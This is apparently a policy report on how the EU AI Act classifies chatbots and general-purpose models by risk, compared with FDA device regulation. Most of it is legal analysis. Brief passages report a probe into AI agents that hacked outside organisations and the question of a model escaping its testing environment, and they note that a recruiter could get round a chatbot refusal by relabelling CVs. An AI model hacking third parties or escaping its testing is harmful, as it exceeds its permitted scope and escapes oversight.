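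- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job description.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating applicants' certificates.

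None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. A chatbot that ranks sixty applicants almost certainly does this. Having a recruiter read every application before deciding makes no difference. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

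The provider judges for itself whether it qualifies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Until 2026 the provider also had to put a short summary of its reasons in the database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed that requirement to reduce paperwork. The provider still has to register which of the four conditions it relies on, but outsiders are now less likely to spot a weak argument.

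### When a user becomes the provider

The Act puts most duties on the provider, but Article 25 can transfer them. A deployer, or anyone else in the supply chain, becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

If a chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out hiring decisions and a recruiter uses it to rank applicants anyway, the recruiter has given the chatbot a new purpose. The recruiter's employer may then have to meet the provider's duties (DLA Piper, 2026). Those duties include writing technical documentation, which few employers could do for a model that another company trained.

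The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known failures and grant it technical access, and the original provider can be fined for refusing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the example would then have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is a reasonable deterrent for a company that knowingly ignores the original provider's terms, but a small firm with sixty CVs may not know it has become a provider.

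Article 25 works less well if the maker describes its chatbot as an assistant for any task. A recruiter who uses it to rank applicants has arguably not changed its intended purpose, and the maker can reply that it never intended the chatbot for hiring in particular. Nobody would then be the provider of a high-risk system, although the applicants would face the same risk.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

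Under paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, authorities would look at everything the provider has written about a system, including its instructions, usage policy, contracts and advertising. If these materials describe the system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and settings and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the whole system is high-risk. This applies in particular where people could feasibly use the system that way and the provider could reasonably foresee it.

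Under the draft guidelines, providers cannot rely on broad disclaimers or generic contract exclusions to avoid a high-risk classification, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Any limit on use must be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials. If a company's terms of service prohibit using its chatbot for hiring decisions but its website shows a manager using it to compare candidates, the website carries more weight.

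The draft has no legal force. The consultation ran until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office would probably follow them, but a company could challenge them in court.

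### The four chatbot uses under the draft

The table applies the draft to the four uses from the start of this report. It compares a chatbot whose maker excludes nothing with one whose maker consistently excludes every listed use.

| Use | Is it in Annex III? | Maker excludes nothing | Maker consistently excludes listed uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | No | The chatbot is high-risk because of its other possible uses | Not high-risk |
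| Ranking job applicants | Yes, under employment | High-risk, and the maker is the provider | The employer may become the provider |
| Explaining a lab result | No | The chatbot is high-risk because of its other possible uses | Not high-risk, unless it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Keeping a lonely teenager company | No | The chatbot is high-risk because of its other possible uses | Not high-risk |

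Only one of the four uses is on the list in Annex III. The health entries there cover areas such as eligibility for public health care, health insurance and emergency triage, but not advice to a patient at home. The patient's chatbot could be high-risk under product law, but only if it is a medical device. That depends on the definition of intended purpose in EU device law, which the AI guidelines cannot change.

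The Act does not list companionship as a prohibited or high-risk use. It bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as young age, in ways likely to cause significant harm, but an ordinary chatbot that a teenager talks to every evening would be hard to fit into either ban. If the teenager speaks aloud and the chatbot infers sadness from the voice, it might count as emotion recognition, which Annex III lists as high-risk. Inferring sadness from text would not count, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data.

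If a chatbot is high-risk under the draft because people could use it for hiring, its provider has to manage foreseeable risks across its whole intended purpose and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. These duties would give the teenager some protection, even though they arise from the chatbot's possible use in hiring. If the provider excluded hiring and the other listed uses, the teenager would lose that protection, although the evening conversations would be just as risky.

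### Closing a loophole or catching every assistant

The case for paragraph 12 is that, without it, the vaguest description would bring the lightest duties. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant benefits from being able to market it for hiring, teaching and credit assessment, and it can see many of these uses in its logs. FDA clearance of heart pumps showed how much a broad statement of intended use can let through, and chatbots are described more broadly than any pump. Article 75 of the Act also offers some support. It provides for compliance checks on general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, which would make little sense if such systems could never be high-risk themselves.

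Critics can also find support in the Act, which separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Commission repeats this distinction in paragraph 10 of the draft but weakens it in paragraph 12 by using foreseeability as a reason to widen the intended purpose. Article 25 of the Act also explicitly covers general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose, which implies that at least some of them start outside the high-risk category.

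The practical objection is that the rule could make nearly every assistant on the market high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, concludes that the rule considerably expands the obligations. A shop's customer service bot would easily avoid the category, since its maker can describe its narrow job. But the maker of a general office assistant would have to prepare for uses from exam marking to asylum decisions, or exclude them all. If every large assistant were high-risk, regulators could no longer use the category to decide where to look first, which is the main reason for having tiers.

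Makers would probably choose exclusion, so much depends on what counts as excluding a use. Paragraph 12 focuses on the wording of documents. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft's chapter on elections also considers the system's behaviour, and leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against uses that would influence elections, such as a chatbot that clearly declines. This is a better test because an inspector can check how the system behaves, but it's harder to pass. Weissman and colleagues found that models told to stay within the FDA's limits for decision support still gave device-like advice, and a recruiter could try to get around a refusal by asking a chatbot to rank sixty "texts" for clarity and experience. A chatbot that refused everything resembling a CV would also turn away applicants who want help with a cover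 letter.

### A ban that does not depend on purpose

In the same year, the Parliament and the governments took a different approach to one kind of harm. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

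This test suits general-purpose image generators well. The provider has to prevent one kind of output and correct the failures that come to light, even if it describes its product as a tool for artists. It does not have to treat the whole product as high-risk.

However, the approach would be difficult to extend to the recruiter. A nude image of a real person is recognisable from the image itself, although the person's consent is not. A ranked list of sixty applicants looks much like a ranked list of sixty essays, and it is lawful to produce. The harm comes from how the recruiter uses the list, which the provider may not be able to see. Health advice falls somewhere in between, because a reply that tells a patient to stop taking a drug is recognisable as risky from its text.

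### What else the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, largely because technical standards and national authorities were late.

| High-risk route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
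| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rule is clear for a lift with an AI safety component, but less so for a chatbot that is on sale in November 2027 and runs on a new model by February 2028. Whether the rules apply to the chatbot depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. If it does not, a company could keep putting new models into an old product for years without having to follow the rules.

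The amendment also narrowed the product route. An AI component that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

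The last change matters most for chatbots because it affects who checks the maker's classification. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems, such as ChatGPT, that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts and some public and financial bodies. National authorities still supervise employers who use such a chatbot.

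One product can therefore have several supervisors. The AI Office would check whether OpenAI had classified ChatGPT correctly. If a recruiter's firm became a provider under Article 25, a national authority would supervise it. Medical device authorities would supervise a version of the chatbot sold as a medical device. The wording of the maker's documents would help determine who has the duties and who enforces them.

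### How the list can change

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which the Parliament or the governments can block within three months (or six, if they extend the period). Article 7 requires that the use belong to one of the eight areas and that its risk be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers factors such as the system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it and what harm it has already done. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

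Health advice and companionship fit poorly into any of the eight areas, so the Commission could hardly add them by itself, however strong the evidence. Adding a new area requires an ordinary change in the law. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the areas need extending. The Advisory Forum, a body of companies and civil society groups that advises on the Act, discussed AI companions as a possible topic for future work at its meeting on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

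Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Annex III list every year. The Commission missed the first deadline, August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), and published the review on 20 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*). For the review, it consulted the member states, asked for public comments and searched databases of AI incidents. Many governments saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally considered any amendment premature because the rules for listed uses did not yet apply.

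The EU appears not to have added any uses to Annex III or removed any since it adopted the Act in 2024. The 2026 amendment left both the annex and the conditions for revising it unchanged. The lack of changes is little evidence either way of whether the list is accurate, because nobody has yet had to comply with the rules for the uses on it. The EU has no record comparable to the FDA's table of reclassifications, which covers devices that doctors had used for years.

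The review of the banned practices gives a better idea of how quickly the system can react. In May 2025, most of the governments that attended a meeting on the review saw no need for new bans. The Commission later confirmed in a letter to a member of the Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By July 2026, within 14 months of the meeting, the Parliament and the same governments had added a ban on them. Public pressure was strong, and an amendment was already under negotiation. A less visible harm, such as a slow decline in the mental health of some teenagers, would not have those advantages.

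The Commission also needs evidence of risk before it can add a use to the list, but it will have less evidence about unlisted uses. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, so the Commission will learn a good deal about the uses already on the list. Providers of other systems have no such duty, so it will have to learn about unlisted uses from journalists, researchers, court cases and the companies themselves.

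The EU's default is the opposite of the FDA's, because a new use of AI carries no high-risk duties until someone shows that it belongs on the list. This burdens harmless uses less, and they far outnumber harmful ones among the things people do with a chatbot. But the people affected by an unforeseen use bear the risk while evidence accumulates.

### Would two assessors agree?

Since providers classify their own systems, the list works only if different people read it in roughly the same way. In a study published in 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tested how easy the list was to apply. It tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used in areas such as marketing, human resources and finance. It put 18% in the high-risk category and 42% outside it, and could not place the remaining 40%, so the share of high-risk systems could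 have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

These figures predate the final Act, so they don't measure how clear the present rules are. The draft guidelines contain more than 130 pages of examples, by Wilson Sonsini's count, which should settle many of the doubtful cases. But the exemption in Article 6(3) creates new doubt, because it adds a judgement about whether a risk is "significant". The appliedAI systems were also mostly tools with a known function. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, since an assessor must first decide what it is for.

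The study also measured only doubt, and two companies can each be sure of their answers and still reach opposite ones. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to have several assessors classify the same systems independently, then compare the results. A regulator could do this cheaply with a few dozen product descriptions before the rules apply in December 2027.

Disagreement may also be deliberate, with a company picking whichever way of measuring risk gives the answer it wants. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They point out that the EU has never published a method for calculating risk, which leaves room for choice in how to estimate probability and severity and how to combine them.

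The probability of a failure depends on whether a company measures it per conversation or per year. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation out of a million. If people have ten million conversations with it in a year, about ten will go wrong, and at least one almost certainly will. Both measures are accurate, but a provider that wants the exemption will prefer the probability per conversation.

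A company can also benefit from checking fewer conversations for harm. If it checks 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, it can report an estimated probability of zero. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 1,000, which would mean up to about 3,000 harmful conversations in a million. Checking fewer conversations makes it easier to find no harm and widens this range. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider could deliberately limit the data it collects for this reason.

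Severity raises a different problem because a lost job opportunity, a privacy breach and an injury have no common unit. The paper suggests ranking harms instead of pricing them. It also argues that multiplying probability by severity does not fit the Act, because a catastrophic but very unlikely harm would be rated as minor. In its interpretation, severity comes first because legislators banned or listed uses that could cause grave harm, and probability matters afterwards, for instance when a provider claims the exemption. That interpretation fits the structure of Article 6 well.

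The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis and gives no example of a company hacking its risk level. Its argument applies to some parts of the system more than others. A provider can see that filtering job applications is in Annex III without calculating anything. Risk hacking becomes possible when the provider claims that its particular system poses no significant risk, or later decides how much risk is acceptable. Providers certainly have an incentive to do it, since a successful claim of no significant risk removes most of their duties, and the authorities see the reasoning only if they ask for it.

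One proposal is for regulators to require estimates under several definitions of probability, so that a company cannot report only the most flattering one. This would be a modest addition to the assessment that providers already have to write. It would do less for general-purpose chatbots, because their makers can influence the risk level more simply through how they describe the product. A company that consistently excludes every use on the EU's high-risk list can stay out of the high-risk category without estimating any risk, even if it can see from its logs that recruiters paste in CVs every day.

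## Can a model be given a risk level apart from its uses?

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models "with systemic risk". A model enters that category because of what it can do, so its provider cannot avoid the category by rewording the product description. Regulators would not need to foresee every use if they could measure capability reliably and capability were a good guide to harm.

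### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission built its original proposal around intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this choice to the AI that worried policy makers in the late 2010s. This was mostly single-purpose statistical software, such as COMPAS, which American judges and probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020. The Commission published its proposal ten months later but kept the approach from its February 2020 policy paper. According to Boine and Rolnick, lawmakers saw this problem only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compare the late additions to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

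The Parliament adopted rules for "foundation models" in June 2023, and that autumn the negotiators considered sorting models into tiers. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from the think tank The Future Society, proposed three. It counted about ten companies making models in the top tier and more than 400 making products in the lowest. It suggested using training compute as a proxy for capability until better measures existed.

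Google argued against giving models a risk level apart from their uses in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. If the negotiators insisted on another tier, Google wanted them to base it on performance tests.

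The negotiators settled on two levels, one for all general-purpose models and a stricter one for those with systemic risk. They added these levels late, as the article numbers show. In Algolia's *Title VIIIa General-Purpose AI Models*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, the new articles are 52a and 52b, inserted among the existing ones.

Boine and Rolnick were writing about a draft of the Act. The final version resolves part of their objection, because a model's entry into the systemic-risk category does not depend on its purpose. But a chatbot built on such a model must still be checked against the high-risk list, which is based on purpose, so the mismatch remains there.

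*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), which the technology industry group CCIA Europe supported, argues that the Act's systemic-risk category is not really risk-based. The Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market or society as a whole, but elsewhere it measures risk by probability and severity. Ebers also thinks that a risk-based law should regulate applications, and a general-purpose model has no particular application. This makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to write precise standards for which risks count as systemic.

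He is right that the two definitions don't match. His complaint that providers have no guidance is out of date, because a 2025 code of practice now sets out which risks they should assess, centered on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. And regulators who covered only applications would again have to find out what the applications are. Carey (2025) is more accurate in *Regulating Uncertainty*, which argues that the Act leaves the uncertainty about these models in place and turns it into a flexible legal category. That flexibility helps a regulator facing unforeseen uses, but it makes the law harder for companies to predict.

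### How a model enters and leaves the category

A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*. Regulators had few agreed tests for that, so the legislators chose training computation as an approximation. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The procedure, which comes from *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, and the Commission's page on *Article 52*, works like this:

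1. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends.
3. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If it fails, the model stays in the category.
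4. The Commission can designate other models, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.
5. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The right to a reassessment covers only designated models. A provider whose model crossed the threshold can object when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 gives it no right to ask again later. This could matter because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. According to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), the Commission thought in 2024 that the threshold caught GPT-4. GPT-4 is now far behind the most advanced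 models, but the number of operations used to train it hasn't changed.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When the Commission considers a designation, it uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*. They are the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), its training data, its training computation, its types of input and output, its results on capability tests, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. Capability tests include how independently the model can act and which tools it can use, and the Commission has written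 that these factors can be decisive. Only the last two criteria concern the people who use the model, and they measure how many there are rather than what they use it for.

### How many models are in it?

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one, and there seems to be no public record of a designation, a successful objection or a removal. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the EU changes a model's risk level, though they can do this for the FDA's product codes.

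Models above the threshold enter the category without being designated, so it can include models even though there have been no designations. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so OpenAI probably accepts that it has at least one such model.

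The Commission has had little time to build a record because it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, so the figure doesn't show how many providers have models in the stricter category.

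### A fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model needs slightly more than 10^25 operations today, a developer could match it with a sixth as many after one year and a thirty-sixth as many, or about 2.8 × 10^23, after two.

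The table extends the calculation to a third year. Its last column uses a lower threshold from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language are together a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Above 10^25 (presumed systemic risk)? | Above 10^23 (general-purpose)? |
|---|---|---|---|
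| 0 | Just over 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | No | No |

At this rate, a capability that legislators thought deserved the strictest duties would drop below the threshold for those duties almost at once, and below the threshold for general-purpose models after about two years and seven months. This assumes that the pace continues and that it applies to dangerous skills as much as to those that benchmarks measure. Neither is certain, but even a much slower rate would only delay the result.

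The companies' own figures also suggest that computation is becoming a weaker guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. Many of these models may still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but they would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

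Kaplan's remark about public estimates matters just as much to a regulator, because if outsiders regularly overestimate a model's training computation, the Commission can't rely on them to identify providers that should have notified it. The Commission depends on the provider's own count, which includes work that can easily be defined in different ways, such as generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning.

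Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with algorithmic improvements and better hardware. The official text of July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, still had the original threshold of 10^25.

It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall, because training a model with that ability takes less computing power every year. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, it has to rise, because ordinary models will soon pass 10^25 as computing power grows. The Commission describes its aim as the second, in line with the definition. But a model does not become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. Falling behind the frontier is a good reason to lift a duty only if being at the frontier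 is what makes a model risky.

### A cheap first filter

A threshold on training computation still has advantages. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, because computation is one of its main costs. A regulator can apply the threshold without testing for dangerous capabilities or listing the model's uses. The threshold puts the burden of argument on the company, much as the FDA's Class III default does for new devices, but without keeping the product off the market.

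Google's paper makes the best case against judging a model's risk by the computation used to train it. A better architecture, dataset or training method can produce a stronger model with fewer operations, and two models trained with the same computation can differ greatly in safety if only one developer tests and cleans its data. Google compares performance tests to crash tests for cars, which check the finished vehicle rather than how it was made.

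The point about architecture and data is right, and Ho and colleagues' estimate supports it. The point about careful developers is mistaken about the threshold's purpose, which is to decide who has to test. A developer that already tests thoroughly should find that duty easier to meet. Crash tests also need an agreed test and a finished car. Google concedes in its own paper that performance evaluations for AI were not yet well established, and a regulator that waits for test results can't use them to decide who must run the tests.

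Ebers adds that the number was political, because France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure, though a regulator could still use a better-chosen one.

A filter like this can include a harmless model, which gives its developer some unnecessary testing and paperwork, or miss a dangerous one, which may mean that nobody outside the company examines it. That is a reason to set a low threshold and make it easy for developers to get harmless models excluded. The Act makes exclusion hard, since it treats successful objections as exceptional. Models below the threshold are covered only if the Commission uses its power to designate them.

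### ESM3, a model that may be too specialised to count

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user gives a model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. These models can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone design a harmful biological agent.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing the biological agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through its developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

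The researchers based these judgements on the model's documentation, without laboratory tests, and they acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. But a regulator doesn't have to be sure that a model is dangerous to decide that it needs testing.

The Act may not cover ESM3, because a model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk. The Act's wording leaves room to argue that ESM3 is general-purpose. The preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. However, ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat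 the ability to generate language, or images and video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They also exclude models built specifically for physical systems.

The model's training computation is also too low to qualify it. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, but it appears to belong to the largest. If so, the version that anyone can download used far less computation and may fall below the guidelines' lower threshold of 10^23.

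The simplest remedy is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines, none of which needs a vote in the Parliament. Qureshi and colleagues prefer this approach. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general or not, would be more robust but slower. The amendment fits the problem better because, although breadth makes a model's uses hard to foresee, a narrow model can still be dangerous in the one field it covers.

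### What a capability level captures and misses

A capability level is most useful for harms that require unusual skill, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers assess what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, so the level doesn't depend on who its customers are or how its maker advertises it.

It can also cover harm that no user intended. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. A list of uses helps little here, because nobody was using the agents for a listed purpose such as hiring or credit scoring. The case also raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes its testing environment.

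But many harms need no advanced capability. People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, though it would fall below any threshold a regulator might set today. A small, cheap model can rank job applicants unfairly or give a lonely teenager bad advice, perhaps more easily than a stronger one. Google's paper acknowledges that less capable models may be riskier if companies deploy them in sensitive areas or release them in ways that let others remove the safety filters.

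A model's capability level doesn't distinguish between its uses. If a chatbot's model is classified as a systemic risk, its provider must test it for large-scale dangers, but the classification doesn't show that the chatbot's output needs closer checking when a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants than when an office worker uses it to write an email.

Assigning a risk level to a model also requires knowing where the model ends and the surrounding system begins, and that boundary is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found no consistent distinction between the two terms. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface. In one of its cases, a Chinese court convicted the developers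 of an app called AlienChat over obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material.

This difficulty arises under Annex XIII because the assessment includes the tools a model can use. Tools usually come with the product built around the model, so the same model could be a text generator in one product and an agent with access to a company's bank account in another. If the Commission assessed the model alone, it could miss the second product. If it assessed the model with every tool someone might connect, it would again have to guess at uses.

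## How much risk is visible before release, and how do regulators learn the rest?

Testing a model before release shows some of what it can do, but not what will happen once millions of people use it. Medical devices have the longest record of what testing before sale reveals and misses. Device reviewers could judge fairly well how bad a failure would be, but not which devices would fail.

### Faults that reviewers did not see

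*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examines 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023 through premarket approval, its most demanding route. By July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had had serious recalls, including 20 with at least one Class I recall, the most serious kind. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main clinical studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

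Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that most features known at the time of approval, including whether an expert panel had met before the decision, did not significantly distinguish the recalled devices from the others. The clearest exception was the device's purpose. Of the 60 devices that support or sustain life, 14 had a Class I recall, compared with six of the other 133. Class I recalls were also more common among devices approved on weaker evidence. A third of the devices approved on a study with no comparison group had one, compared with 6% of those tested against a group treated at the same time.

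Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required another study after approval (40% against 23%). The agency may have been right to doubt these devices, or the extra studies may have found more faults. With only 20 Class I cases, the researchers could easily have missed moderate differences between other groups.

In 72% of the recalls, the cause dated from before the device went on sale, and design problems were among the most common causes. These faults were present when the FDA reviewed the devices, but it took more patients and more time to expose them. Longer trials would find more such faults, but they couldn't test a use that nobody has thought of.

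### Higher class, higher risk

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recalls of devices with premarket approval (mostly Class III) and devices with 510(k) clearance (mostly Class II), which is a rough way to check whether a device's class matches its risk. The study tracked devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
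|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| At least one Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and the Class I recall rate was 7.3 times as high. The classes therefore track risk, even though devices in the strictest class had passed a much harder review.

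Earlier researchers mostly reached the opposite conclusion, and one group estimated that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues explain that many of these studies looked only at recalled devices and ignored how many more 510(k) devices there are. An agency that collects AI incidents could make the same mistake. It can learn little from ten reports of bad medical advice unless it knows whether a thousand or a hundred million people asked for medical advice.

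However, the strictest class is a poor guide to where most of the harm occurs. Of the 232 devices with a Class I recall, 216 had come through the lighter route, because far more devices take that route. Similarly, a common chatbot use with a small risk per conversation could harm more people than a rare and dangerous one.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA watches devices with premarket approval more closely, which may raise their recall rate. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant with major safety problems, without a formal recall. Dubin and colleagues think a metal-on-metal hip implant with a Class II recall did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall, the most serious class.

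Devices also change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices with premarket approval and 10,766 later supplements (about 29 per device), which are applications to change a device, its label or its approved uses. Devices with more supplements had more recalls. The changes may have introduced faults, or makers may have kept changing devices that were already faulty.

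### AI devices and unexpected use

Recalls of AI medical devices are often associated with problems in how people use them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 were recalled after a median of 458 days. The study matched the devices with reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and with safety notices from 18 European countries.

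The most common problem found among the 43 recalled devices was that people had not used the software as its manufacturer expected. This affected 12 devices, while 11 had software that did not work properly and ten had unexpected output. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 39% were recalled, compared with 4% of the rest. The numbers are small, and the category includes ordinary mistakes as well as new purposes. But most of these devices were narrow radiology products for trained staff, so unexpected use is probably at least as common with a chatbot for the general public.

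Testing before release still helps. Recalls affected 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Healthcare Dive reports a similar pattern in another study of 950 AI devices, in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation.

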